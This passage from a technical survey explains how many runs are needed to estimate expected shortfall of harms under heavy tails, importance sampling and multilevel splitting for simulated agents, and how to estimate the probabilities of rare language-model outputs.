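When a is between 1 and 2, a Pareto loss has a finite mean and therefore a finite ES, but its variance is infinite. The variance formulas no longer apply, so we have to find the size of the error another way.

The largest of n losses is typically about n^(1/a), since each run exceeds that value with probability 1/n. Losses of this size dominate the random error in the sum of the tail losses. The plain estimator divides the sum by αn, so its error is typically of order

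n^(1/a) / (αn) = n^(−(a − 1)/a) / α

Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives

n ≈ (1/(αε))^(a/(a − 1))

up to a constant. At a = 1.5 the exponent is 3. A tail 100 times rarer then takes a million times as many runs, and halving the error takes eight times as many. As a approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit.

With relative error r in place of ε, the formula becomes n ≈ (1/α)·(1/r)^(a/(a − 1)). The number of runs is again proportional to 1/α, as it was for a = 3, but the heavier tail raises the exponent on 1/r, so reducing the relative error takes more additional runs.

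Higher confidence also requires many more runs. At α = 0.01 and a = 1.5, ES is 64.6. With about 1.5 million runs, there is a 5% chance that a single loss adds at least 10% to the estimate. The number of runs needed to keep this chance below δ grows as (1/δ)^(1/(a − 1)), which is 1/δ² here. Lowering the chance to 0.5% would therefore take about 150 million runs.

### What a limit on a moment buys

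Nobody knows in advance that a harm score follows a Pareto distribution. A weaker assumption is that some moment of the loss is finite and has a known limit: E[L^(1+λ)] ≤ M, for some λ between 0 and 1. A λ below 1 allows infinite variance. Under this assumption, Mulumudi and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the plain estimator is at most

(2/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · (ln(2/δ)/n)^(λ/(1+λ))

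Solving for n gives a number of runs proportional to (1/(αε))^((1+λ)/λ). This is the Pareto formula with 1 + λ in place of a.

The match is close but not exact, because a Pareto loss has finite moments only of order below a. For a = 1.5, the moment of order 1.4 is 15 and gives an exponent of 3.5. Using order 1.49 lowers the exponent to 3.04 but increases the moment to 150, which raises the constant.

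The logarithmic dependence on δ is doubtful. The preprint's own derivation gives a margin that grows with n when λ is below 1, and the preprint then cites "known results" for the logarithm. The Pareto calculation rules out the logarithm for the plain estimator's overestimates, because a single huge loss is far more likely than an exponential bound allows. An exponential bound is possible for underestimates, because a single non-negative loss can't pull the average far down.

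Mulumudi and colleagues also claim that the rate is minimax optimal, which means no method can improve on it for every loss that satisfies the moment limit. Their theorem concerns choosing the option with the lowest ES from a list, and the hardest case in the proof is a rare spike whose probability shrinks as n grows.

Two systems illustrate the difficulty. One never causes a loss. The other causes a loss of t with probability p and none otherwise, subject to E[L^1.5] ≤ 1. If p is 1 in 10,000, t can be as large as 464, and ES at α = 0.01 is 4.64. A sample of 10,000 runs from the harmful system contains no loss 37% of the time, and then no method can tell it from the harmless one. With the same probability, a million runs can miss a rarer, larger loss that gives an ES of 1.0, and a billion runs can miss one that gives an ES of 0.1. Each tenfold gain in accuracy takes 1,000 times as many runs,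 consistent with the exponent of 3.

The hardest spike is a different system at each n, so the minimax claim alone doesn't show that any fixed system needs this many runs. The Pareto loss shows this for the plain estimator, because when a is just above 1 + λ, it is a fixed distribution that satisfies a moment limit and has nearly the same exponent. An assessor who knew that the tail was Pareto could do better by fitting its shape, but that is a much stronger assumption than a finite moment.

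### When severity has no known limit

Without the moment limit, the spike can be as large as we like. For any system and any number of runs n, we can add an extra loss of T to each run with probability 1/(100n). About 99% of n-run samples from the altered system contain no extra loss and look just like samples from the original. But we can make the altered system's ES larger than any number we choose by raising T.

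Suppose a method computes a ceiling on ES from n runs and is right at least 95% of the time for every possible system. On samples from the original system, its ceiling must exceed the altered system's ES at least 94% of the time, however large T is. The ceiling is therefore infinite in at least 94% of samples. This holds for every n, so no finite sample gives a useful ceiling on ES.

The quantile bounds in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* need no assumption about the tail. For example, the largest of 299 losses is at least the tail quantile at α = 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. The same paper argued that ES bounds require a tail that is not heavy. Three of its four authors later relaxed this requirement to a finite moment in the 2019 work on light and heavy tails.

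The limit M has to come from outside the sample, because every moment of a finite list of losses is finite. For example, a trading agent can't lose more than its account and credit allow. A record of past runs with no huge losses doesn't provide such a limit.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the cost under each assumption is:

| What we assume about the loss | Runs for absolute error ε | Factor for a tail 100 times rarer | Runs for relative error r |
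|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 (worst case) | 1/(αε²) | 100 | no single number covers every case |
| Exponential | 1/(αε²) | 100 | 1/(α·ln²(1/α)·r²) |
| Pareto, a above 2 | α^(−(1 + 2/a))/ε² | 2,150 at a = 3 | 1/(αr²) |
| Pareto, a between 1 and 2 | (1/(αε))^(a/(a − 1)) | 1 million at a = 1.5 | (1/α)·(1/r)^(a/(a − 1)) |
| Known limit on E[L^(1+λ)] (worst case) | (1/(αε))^((1+λ)/λ) | 10,000 at λ = 1; 1 million at λ = 0.5 | no single number covers every case |
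| Nothing | no finite number | none | no finite number |

### Cutting off the largest losses

Some estimators stop one huge loss from dominating the result. By allowing some bias, they reduce the number of runs needed for high confidence, but that number still grows as the same power of 1/α.

Prashanth and colleagues use truncation. Their estimator adds up the losses that lie between the sample quantile and a limit B, then divides by αn. For the i-th run the limit is

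B_i = (u·i / ln(1/δ))^(1/p)

where u is a known limit on the moment of order p, and p is above 1 and at most 2. A loss above its limit counts as zero. They prove that the chance of an error above ε is at most 8·exp(−cn(αε)^(p/(p − 1))), where c depends on the distribution. The exponent p/(p − 1) is the same as before, but the number of runs now grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Going from a 5% to a 0.5% chance of error multiplies ln(1/δ) by 1.8, compared with the hundredfold increase for the plain estimator at a = 1.5. Like Brown's, their proof assumes a continuous loss.

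For the Pareto loss with a = 1.5, we could set p = 1.4 and u just above 15. At δ = 0.05, the limit is then about 3.2 for the first run and 2,270 for the ten-thousandth. The worst 1% of losses start at 21.5, which is above the limit for each of the first 14 runs, so those runs cannot contribute to the estimate.

Truncation always removes harm, so it biases estimates towards understating the risk. Suppose we set a fixed limit of 1,000 on this loss. Only one run in 31,600 exceeds it, and 73% of samples of 10,000 runs contain no such loss. Even so, discarding these losses lowers the expected shortfall from 64.6 to 55.1, and counting each as exactly 1,000 lowers it to 58.3.

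Mulumudi and colleagues show that the bias of the capped version is at most M/(αλB^λ). They let the cap B grow as (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)), so the bias shrinks at the same rate as the random error. Both choices of limit depend on a moment that the assessor must supply. If that number is too low, the estimates will agree well with one another but still understate the risk.

Another remedy, median-of-means, splits the runs into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. One huge loss can distort only the average of the block that contains it. Mulumudi and colleagues combine this with capping. For each threshold t in the minimisation formula, they take the median over blocks, then choose the t that gives the lowest value.

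Their version also tolerates some corrupted observations, such as runs that a faulty grader scored wrongly. If a fraction c of the runs is corrupted, the error bound gains a term proportional to (Mc)^(λ/(1+λ))/α, and adding more runs does not reduce it. At α = 0.01, the whole tail could consist of corrupted runs if 1% of all runs are corrupted.

The median understates ES when most blocks contain no severe losses. For the earlier system that loses 464 once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 100,000 runs contains about ten of these losses, which the plain estimator counts. But if the sample is split into 30 blocks, about 72% of them contain none, and the median-of-means estimate is almost always zero. Using fewer blocks would help, but one of the preprint's lemmas requires at least 24 at 95% confidence. The method treats a rare, severe loss as an outlier, which is reasonable if large values are likely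 to be grading errors but dangerous if they are real.

### One run can reverse a comparison

Suppose a developer tests two systems and releases the one with the lower estimated ES. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that, with heavy tails, changing a single observation can reverse this choice even when one system is clearly safer. In their construction, the chance of drawing a sample that can be reversed this way is at least of order n^(−λ)/(ln n)², where 1 + λ is the order of the highest finite moment.

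Option A has a loss of zero on slightly more than a fraction 1 − α of runs, and a heavy-tailed loss on the rest. Option B has the same loss plus a small penalty whenever A's loss is positive, so B is usually worse. But when A's loss falls between n and 2n, B's loss is reduced by an amount proportional to n. Such losses are so rare that A still has the lower true ES. But if exactly one appears in the sample, the reduction makes B look safer. Replacing that run with a zero makes A look safer again.

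Two fixed systems behave in much the same way as these options, which change with n. Let system A have the Pareto loss with a = 1.5, and let every loss of system B be 20% larger. At α = 0.01, their ES values are 64.6 and 77.6. If we run each system a million times, there is about a 2% chance that A's sample contains a single loss large enough to cancel this difference. With 100 million runs each, the chance is still about 0.2%.

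A developer can recompute both estimates without their largest losses to see whether one run decided the comparison. This check will not reveal whether B looks safer because its sample happened to miss a huge loss.

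## Simulated systems with known inputs: importance sampling

Under plain sampling, nearly all runs are harmless and provide little information about the tail. With a simulator, the assessor can choose the inputs, such as the wind, the road layout or the starting position, and may also know how likely each input is in ordinary use. Importance sampling draws dangerous inputs far more often than they occur in ordinary use, then weights each run to correct for this. This can reduce the number of runs needed from millions to a few thousand, but if the sampler misses one kind of failure, the estimate is too low even though its measured error looks small.

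### Changing the distribution and undoing the change

Let p(x) be the density of inputs in ordinary use, and let q(x) be the density the assessor samples from, called the proposal. A run on input x gets the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), known as the likelihood ratio. If the proposal draws an input 400 times too often, each run on it counts as 1/400 of a run. For any quantity g(x),

E_q[w(x)·g(x)] = ∫ q(x)·(p(x)/q(x))·g(x) dx = ∫ p(x)·g(x) dx = E_p[g(x)]

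The proposal q cancels in the expectation, so the weighted average is correct on average for any q that is positive wherever p·g is not zero. For a failure probability, this means the proposal's support has to contain the failure domain (*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, 2025).

To estimate ES, we sort the runs by loss and add up their weights from the worst downwards until the total reaches αn. The loss at that point is the quantile estimate v̂, and the ES estimate is

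v̂ + Σ w_i·(L_i − v̂)₊ / (αn)

With every weight equal to 1, this is the plain estimator. For large n its variance is Var_q[w·(L − v)₊]/(nα²). The average of w·(L − v)₊ is the same under every proposal, so proposals differ only in the mean square:

E_q[w²·(L − v)₊²] = E_p[w·(L − v)₊²]

The variance is therefore small if the weights are small throughout the tail, and very large if some severe loss has a large weight. The best proposal is proportional to p(x)·(L(x) − v)₊. It makes w·(L − v)₊ the same on every run, so the variance is zero, but computing its weights requires the average excess we want to estimate. Practical methods try to approximate this proposal.

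### An example with one input

Take the exponential loss from before, with P(L > x) = e^(−x), and let the input be the loss itself. At α = 0.0001 the tail quantile is 9.21 and ES is 10.21. Suppose we sample from an exponential distribution with a mean of 9.21 instead of 1. Then

w(x) = 9.21·e^(−x + x/9.21)

About 37% of the samples now lie above the quantile, instead of 0.01%. A sample at the quantile has weight 0.0025, and larger losses have smaller weights. The variance of the ES estimate falls from about 20,000/n to 6.4/n.

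If we set the proposal's mean to the tail quantile at each level, the runs needed for ±0.1 at 95% confidence are:

| α | Plain sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 76,000 | 1,300 |
| 0.0001 | 7.7 million | 2,500 |
| 0.000001 | 768 million | 3,600 |

The right-hand column grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/α.

A proposal can put even more of its runs in the tail and still estimate ES badly. A normal curve centred at 10 with a standard deviation of 1 puts 79% of its runs above the quantile at α = 0.0001. But the normal density falls much faster than e^(−x), so the weights grow without limit as x increases, and the variance is infinite. More than half of all sets of 2,500 runs from this curve contain no loss above 13.5. Losses that large contribute 0.07 to ES, so the estimate is usually a little low. Very rarely, a loss of 15 occurs, with a weight 1,800 times that of a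 loss of 10, and that single run adds almost 5 to the estimate.

### Stretching moderately bad inputs

The exponential example was easy because we knew where the bad inputs were. Deo and Murthy designed an algorithm for cases where the loss is a black box with many inputs, such as a neural network's output or the solution of a planning problem. It needs the density of the inputs and a way to compute the loss for any input, and it works as follows:

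1. Draw n input vectors X from their ordinary distribution.
2. Stretch each vector. The algorithm multiplies its largest component by r^(1/ρ), where ρ is the power at which the loss grows with its inputs, and multiplies smaller components by less. The factor r is h·ln ln(1/α), where h is a tuning constant.
3. Give the stretched vector Z the weight p(Z)/p(X) times the Jacobian of the stretch, which accounts for the stretch spreading the inputs over a larger volume.
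4. Run the system on each Z and compute the quantile and ES from the weighted losses.

With a single exponential input and ρ = 1, stretching by r gives an exponential proposal with mean r, so the example above uses a stretch of 9.21. The algorithm's formula with h = 2.6 would give a stretch of 5.8 at α = 0.0001, which would need about 3,200 runs, and 6.8 at α = 0.000001, which would need about 5,800. A stretch well below the quantile therefore still works.

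The method relies on extreme failures resembling enlarged moderate ones. Inputs that push the loss above v/r are far more common than those that push it above v, and the sample already contains some of them. Stretching moves these inputs to where the loss exceeds v and keeps their relative proportions roughly right.

Deo and Murthy prove that the number of runs needed then grows more slowly than any fixed power of 1/α, while for plain sampling it grows about as fast as 1/α. In the exponential case, a stretch of r needs a number of runs roughly proportional to r·(1/α)^(1/r), and r increases slowly as α shrinks, so the exponent 1/r falls towards zero. The theorem describes the limit of ever rarer tails and gives no constant, so an assessor can't use it to calculate how many runs are needed.

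Its assumptions are also fairly demanding. The loss must be large only when inputs are large, and for large inputs it must grow like a fixed power of their size. This rules out every loss with an upper limit, including pass-or-fail scores. The inputs' joint distribution must keep its shape further out in the tail. Normal, exponential and somewhat heavier tails qualify, but Pareto tails do not. The same two researchers had proposed a related scheme for power-law inputs in 2020, but they say it falls short of the best possible variance reduction. If a failure begins only at extreme inputs, the moderate samples show no sign of it, so the method has no relevant samples to stretch.

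They tested the algorithm on three problems, repeating each estimate 50 times:

- The completion time of a project with seven tasks, whose delays have tails heavier than exponential. With 1,000 runs, the relative error did not grow as α fell from 10^(−3) to 10^(−7). Plain sampling needed about 200,000 runs to match it at 10^(−3.5).
- The total loss on a portfolio of ten positions. With 1,000 runs the relative error was 3% to 4% at every level from 10^(−3.5) to 10^(−7). Plain sampling again needed about 200,000 runs at 10^(−3.5), and by the 1/α rule would need hundreds of millions at 10^(−7).
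- The burnt area predicted by a small neural network trained on forest-fire records. With 517 runs, the error was 4% to 6% for ES and 7% to 10% for the quantile. Plain sampling needed about 7,000 runs for a 4% error at α = 0.01.

The savings are about 200-fold at α = 10^(−3.5) and 14-fold at 0.01. All three problems suit the assumptions well. In the portfolio problem, the error stayed below 5% for any h between 1.5 and 3.5, so h did not need precise tuning, though trying several values takes extra runs. Deo and Murthy chose h by comparing the measured variation of the estimates. That variation is a reasonable guide only if no failures are missing from the sample.

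### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Many simulated systems fail at particular combinations of ordinary inputs, which stretching won't find. In an early approach to such systems, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a neural network to predict the chance that an agent fails from a given starting condition. They tested it on a car in a racing simulator, where any collision with a wall was a failure, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing.

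Training such a predictor takes many examples of failure, and a good agent rarely fails. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after training for 300,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records of the same agent from earlier in its training, when it fell more often. The predictions don't have to reflect how much safer the final agent is. If every starting condition became ten times safer during training, the predictions would all be ten times too high, but the proposal built from them would be the same.

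The method samples from the proposal distribution q by rejection. It draws a starting condition x from its ordinary distribution p, looks up the predicted failure probability f(x), and runs the agent with probability √f(x). Otherwise it discards x, which wastes little compute because the predictor needs much less than the simulator. The method uses the square root because the agent and its environment behave randomly even from a fixed start. When each run is weighted by p/q, the mean square is ∫ p²f/q, which is smallest when q is proportional to p·√f. A start with 100 times the predicted failure probability is therefore 10 times as likely to be run once drawn.

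The savings depended on the task:

| Task | Driving: plain | Driving: predictor | Humanoid: plain | Humanoid: predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median agent) | 1,000 episodes | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, at 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The number of runs needed to find a failure fell by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid, but the number needed to estimate the failure rate fell by factors of only 14 and 34. Testing the most dangerous start repeatedly is enough to find one failure, whereas estimating the rate requires sampling every kind of failure, including those from starts that look fairly safe. Red-teaming results are therefore easy to misread, because a method that finds failures quickly may be poor at measuring how often they happen.

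Even the estimates that took less computation helped in choosing between agents. Plain testing found no failures in 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid agent, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by plain testing.

The approach assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the final agent has a new weakness, the predictor may rate those starts as safe, and with a limited number of runs the estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures, which at most doubles the number of runs. They also argue that their predictor covered all the failures, because badly undersampling one kind would have made the variance very large. They offer better evidence by comparing their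 estimates with 5 million plain episodes of driving and 20 million of the humanoid, but this check is practical only when failures are common enough for plain sampling to find. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) adapts learned predictors to new systems when test data are scarce.

### Reaching rare failures in stages

If a simulator gives a graded safety score, we can estimate the probability of a rare failure in steps. Suppose one run in ten scores below some level, a tenth of those score below a stricter level, and so on for six levels. The chance that a run scores below the sixth level is one in a million, but each step only requires estimating a probability of about 0.1. It is difficult to draw inputs whose runs already score below a given level. These methods usually take the worst runs so far and perturb their inputs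 at random, using rules that keep the inputs distributed as they would be among all runs below that level.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) makes three changes to this scheme. It replaces the hard cut-offs with gradual penalties, so that each stage overlaps more with the next. It uses the gradient of the safety score to steer inputs towards failure. It also trains a neural network to map the inputs at each stage to a common shape, which makes the ratio between neighbouring stages easier to estimate. In theory, the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows as the square of log(1/p), where p is the failure probability, compared with 1/p for plain sampling.

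Each method in their comparison had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls. Taking square roots of their mean squared errors over ten trials gives these relative errors:

| System | Failures per million | Plain sampling | Stages with hard cut-offs | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input test function | 3.6 | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Mountain car | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
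| Rocket landing, design 1 | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing agent A | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent B | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

For the first rocket, plain sampling would need about 108 times as many runs to match the neural method. For the mountain car, a simple control task, it would need only 2.6 times as many, and using stages with hard cut-offs did worse than plain sampling. The mountain car's failures occupy a thin, curved region of inputs, so random perturbations keep falling outside it. How many runs these methods save depends on more than the rarity of the failure.

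Racing agents A and B had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but A failed about two and a half times as often. Only the neural method could distinguish them at the lowest rewards.

These experiments estimate failure probabilities, but the same stages can also give ES. They estimate P(L > x) at increasing thresholds x. Dividing the area under that curve beyond v by α gives the average excess over v, and adding v gives ES.

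The guarantee assumes large samples and perturbations that explore each stage fully. The method needs a graded score, as well as gradients or a fitted approximation that supplies them. Uesato and colleagues explained that they did not use staged methods because "fell over" and "did not fall over" offer no intermediate levels. Someone usually has to design those levels by hand. *SCARCE* (2026) calls this the bottleneck of the classical approach and tries to learn the levels from data instead.

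### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose a system has one input, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and fails with a loss of 1 if the input is above 4 or below −4. Each of the two kinds of failure has a probability of 0.0000317, so at α = 0.0001 the true ES is 0.63. An assessor knows only about the failures above 4, so they sample from a normal distribution centred at 4. With 1,000 runs, their estimate of ES is about 0.32, with a reported 95% margin of ±0.04.

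Nothing in the sample indicates that half the risk is missing. The chance that one run from this proposal lands below −4 is about 6 in 10^16. Such a run would have a weight of at least 26 billion and would raise the estimated failure probability to at least 26 million. The estimator is unbiased only because its average over all possible samples includes these absurd values. The proposal also meets the formal condition on coverage, because a normal density is positive everywhere.

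Checking the average weight doesn't help either. Weights average 1 over the proposal, but the missing failures contribute only 0.0000317 to that average.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a general version of this result for two failure regions when the proposal targets only one. The estimate concentrates on a value that can be far too low, while the measured relative error stays small. In *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026), the estimate from a sampler aimed at one of four symmetric regions settles at a quarter of the true probability. Arief, Bai and colleagues warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* (2021) that black-box AI systems are especially exposed to this problem, because the classical guarantees rely on an analysis of the system's structure that nobody can carry out for a black box.

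The obvious remedy is to sample from a mixture that includes every known region. In the example, drawing half the runs from a curve centred at 4 and half from one centred at −4 gives the correct ES of 0.63 with the same relative error as before. This requires knowing about both regions, and *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) notes that finding every region can take a prohibitive amount of computation when there are many inputs. The paper also questions whether low variance is the right standard. If the second region began at −5 instead of −4, leaving it out would still make the variance enormous, but the estimate would be less than 1% too low. An omitted region matters if it holds much of the risk, and we can't determine that from the sample.

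Adaptive methods search for the regions by drawing some runs, fitting a new proposal to the worst of them, and repeating. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tested this on a problem with three failure regions. A proposal with light tails lost the third region during the iterations and gave biased estimates, while one with heavier tails kept sampling further out and had a better chance of finding it. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) draws from several proposals at once for a similar reason.

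Another precaution, defensive sampling, takes a fixed share of runs from the ordinary distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so a single run can no longer produce an absurd estimate. It is still unlikely to find the missing region. In the example, 1,000 runs would include 100 ordinary ones, with a 0.3% chance that at least one lands below −4. The protection is also weaker for systems that act in steps, because a run's weight is the product of the weights at each step, as *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) points out. Even if each step's weight is at most 1.1, a run of 100 steps can have a weight of nearly 14,000.

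Some methods give an upper bound on the failure rate instead of an estimate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) reports that the leading method with a correctness guarantee can give only such a bound, under certain conditions, and presents this as a practical limitation. For a certificate, however, an upper bound is what we need, provided it isn't too loose and its conditions hold.

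### When the input distribution comes from data

Every weight has p(x) in its numerator. In a finance textbook p is given, but for a robot or a car someone has to estimate it from records of real conditions. Errors in that estimate carry over into the ES estimate, and running the simulator for longer doesn't reduce them.

In the exponential example, suppose the mean of 1 is itself an estimate from 100 real observations, so its standard error is 10%. ES is proportional to the mean, so at α = 0.0001 the 95% margin on ES is about ±2, even with unlimited simulation. Reducing this margin to ±0.1 takes about 40,000 real observations, whereas the simulation needs only 2,500 runs. The 40,000 observations are still far fewer than the 7.7 million that plain sampling needs, but only because we assumed the distribution was exponential.

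Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, calculated how much such an assumption reduces the number of observations needed to estimate the probability p that a variable exceeds a high threshold. For a relative error of 10% at 95% confidence, their formula for a variable known to be exponential gives about 68,000 observations at p = 10^(−4) and 154,000 at 10^(−6), compared with 4.8 million and 480 million with no assumption. The number for an exponential variable grows only as the square of log(1/p). They found the same growth for a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance and, to their surprise, for a Pareto distribution.

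They also question the usual 95% confidence level for catastrophic risks. If an assessor assumes the worst whenever the estimate might have failed, a 5% chance of failure far outweighs a p of one in a million. Their bounds depend on the permitted chance of error δ only through log(1/δ), so making δ as small as p takes fairly little extra computation.

All of these savings disappear if the assumed family of distributions is wrong. Ahn and colleagues fitted two distributions to the same data, which had a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. Under a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding 16.3 was about 4 in a million. Under a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible family that allows heavy tails, it was about 1,000 times higher. An importance sampler could estimate either probability precisely, but its error margin would not account for the difference between them.

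Deo and Murthy's forest-fire problem has this limitation. They trained their network on real records but chose the distribution of its weather inputs for the experiment, so the error of 4% to 6% applies to hypothetical weather. Sinha and colleagues also assume a known input distribution, and warn that a gap between it and real conditions could lead to overconfidence in the system.

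## Language models: estimating the chance of a rare harmful output

For a robot or a car, someone has to estimate how likely each input is. For a language model, we don't know which prompts people will send, but we can compute the exact probability of any answer to a given prompt. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes the probability of every possible next token before choosing one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so importance sampling over answers needs no outside data to compute its weights.

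### From a probability to expected shortfall

Most of this research estimates the probability p of a harmful output, not ES. As before, ES = min(1, p/α) for a pass-or-fail harm. An assessor who only needs ES to within ±0.1 can ignore harms much rarer than the tail. At α = 0.001, for example, a harm with p below 1 in 10,000 adds less than 0.1 to ES. Probabilities of one in a billion matter if α is about as small, if the loss has no upper limit, or if inputs rare in testing become common later.

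For a graded harm, as with the staged simulations, ES comes from the probabilities of exceeding each threshold above the tail quantile v:

ES = v + (1/α) × ∫ P(L > t) dt, from v upward

With only a few grades the integral becomes a short sum. Suppose a grader scores answers in steps of 0.25, with these probabilities:

| Score | 0.25 or more | 0.5 or more | 0.75 or more | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
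| Probability | 0.004 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |

At α = 0.001 the tail quantile is 0.5, because only 0.0004 of answers score higher. ES is then 0.5 + 0.25 × (0.0004 + 0.0001)/0.001 = 0.625.

If all four probabilities were half as large, ES would be 0.5, and if they were twice as large it would be 0.75. A pass-or-fail score that counts 0.75 or more as harm gives an ES of 0.4, and the same errors in the probabilities would change it to 0.2 or 0.8. The graded score is less sensitive here because much of its ES comes from v.

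### One prompt or many

A harmful output can be rare because few prompts lead to it, or because the model seldom gives it even when the prompt invites it. Let Q be the chance of a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The overall probability p is the average of Q over the prompts people send. If we draw m prompts and sample k answers to each, the variance of the estimate of p is

( Var(Q) + E[Q(1 − Q)]/k ) / m

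More answers per prompt, or a cleverer way of sampling them, reduce only the second term. The three systems below all have p = 1 in 10,000, and so the same ES for a pass-or-fail harm. The table gives the number of prompts needed to estimate p to within 10% at 95% confidence:

| Where the harm comes from | Prompts, with one answer each | Prompts, if we could learn each Q exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has Q = 1 in 10,000 | 3.8 million | 1 |
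| One prompt in 1,000 has Q = 0.1, the rest have 0 | 3.8 million | 384,000 |
| One prompt in 10,000 has Q = 1, the rest have 0 | 3.8 million | 3.8 million |

A better way of estimating Q would therefore help a great deal with the system in the top row and not at all with the one in the bottom row. Each study below deals with one kind of randomness, so a reduction in runs reported for one prompt doesn't apply to a population of prompts.

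### Rare tokens from random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, varied the input and made the output deterministic by always taking the token with the highest logit, the raw score a model gives each possible next token. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers. Each input was a string of 21 to 34 tokens, mostly drawn independently at random, from one of eight distributions such as Python code or Spanish text.

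Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top-ranked output. For each model and distribution, they picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the reference values by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model calls, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

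Researchers have tried two forms of importance sampling. One raises the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token tends to raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs and favours those with a high target logit, so it can also find combinations of tokens that jointly raise that logit.

The other two methods extrapolate from activations, the numbers a network computes internally before its output. The simpler one fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other, called quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. About 65,000 real activations give 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. If the parts are independent and contribute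 equally, finding an event of probability p takes about 1/√p samples instead of 1/p, so a one-in-a-billion event takes about 32,000 samples instead of a billion.

Taking square roots of their mean squared errors in log probability gives the typical factor by which each method was wrong:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
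| Normal curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, and its random-walk version overtook the simpler one as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think this shift happened because tokens interact more in larger models. The decomposition improved with more samples but levelled off before it matched importance sampling, because its two parts are uncorrelated but not independent.

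Even in the best result for the four-layer model, estimates are typically off by a factor of five, so an ES of 0.1 could easily come out as 0.02 or 0.5.

### When the estimate is zero

The errors in the table are also smaller than an assessor should expect. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which makes the error in log probability infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the reference probabilities of the other tokens. An assessor cannot make this adjustment without those reference probabilities.

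Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the comparison again without this adjustment. They also fixed a bug in the decomposition and added a new method. Their scoring rule gives an estimate x of a true probability p the penalty

p^(k − 2) × ∫ (t − p)/(t + c)^k dt, from p to x

The small constant c keeps the penalty finite when x is zero. The setting k controls the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates. At k = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high gets about the same penalty as one ten times too low, and a larger k penalizes underestimates more. The rule is "proper", meaning that an estimator gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting the true probability.

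At k = 1.5 a tenfold error costs about 3. With the c that Parulekar and Liu chose, an estimate of zero for an event with probability one in 10 million costs about 330. The average penalties were:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
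| Multilevel splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Importance sampling dropped from first to last because it often found no input that produced the target. The gap depends on c, which sets the penalty for an estimate of zero. But when Parulekar and Liu varied c over four orders of magnitude, splitting still led at one and four layers and nearly tied at two.

Their splitting method applies the staged approach used for simulators to a model's activations, which, unlike text, can be perturbed slightly. It starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by how far the target's logit is above or below the highest other logit. At each stage it keeps the top 40%, copies them to get back to 2,000, and perturbs the copies. Reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages.

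The perturbations have to follow some distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu fitted one to ordinary inputs. The result depends on the tail of the fitted distribution. In a test on 12 tokens with inputs made of hexadecimal characters, a normal distribution gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of the tokens, while their usual heavier-tailed distribution did so for only one. Some of the activations may also not correspond to any possible input.

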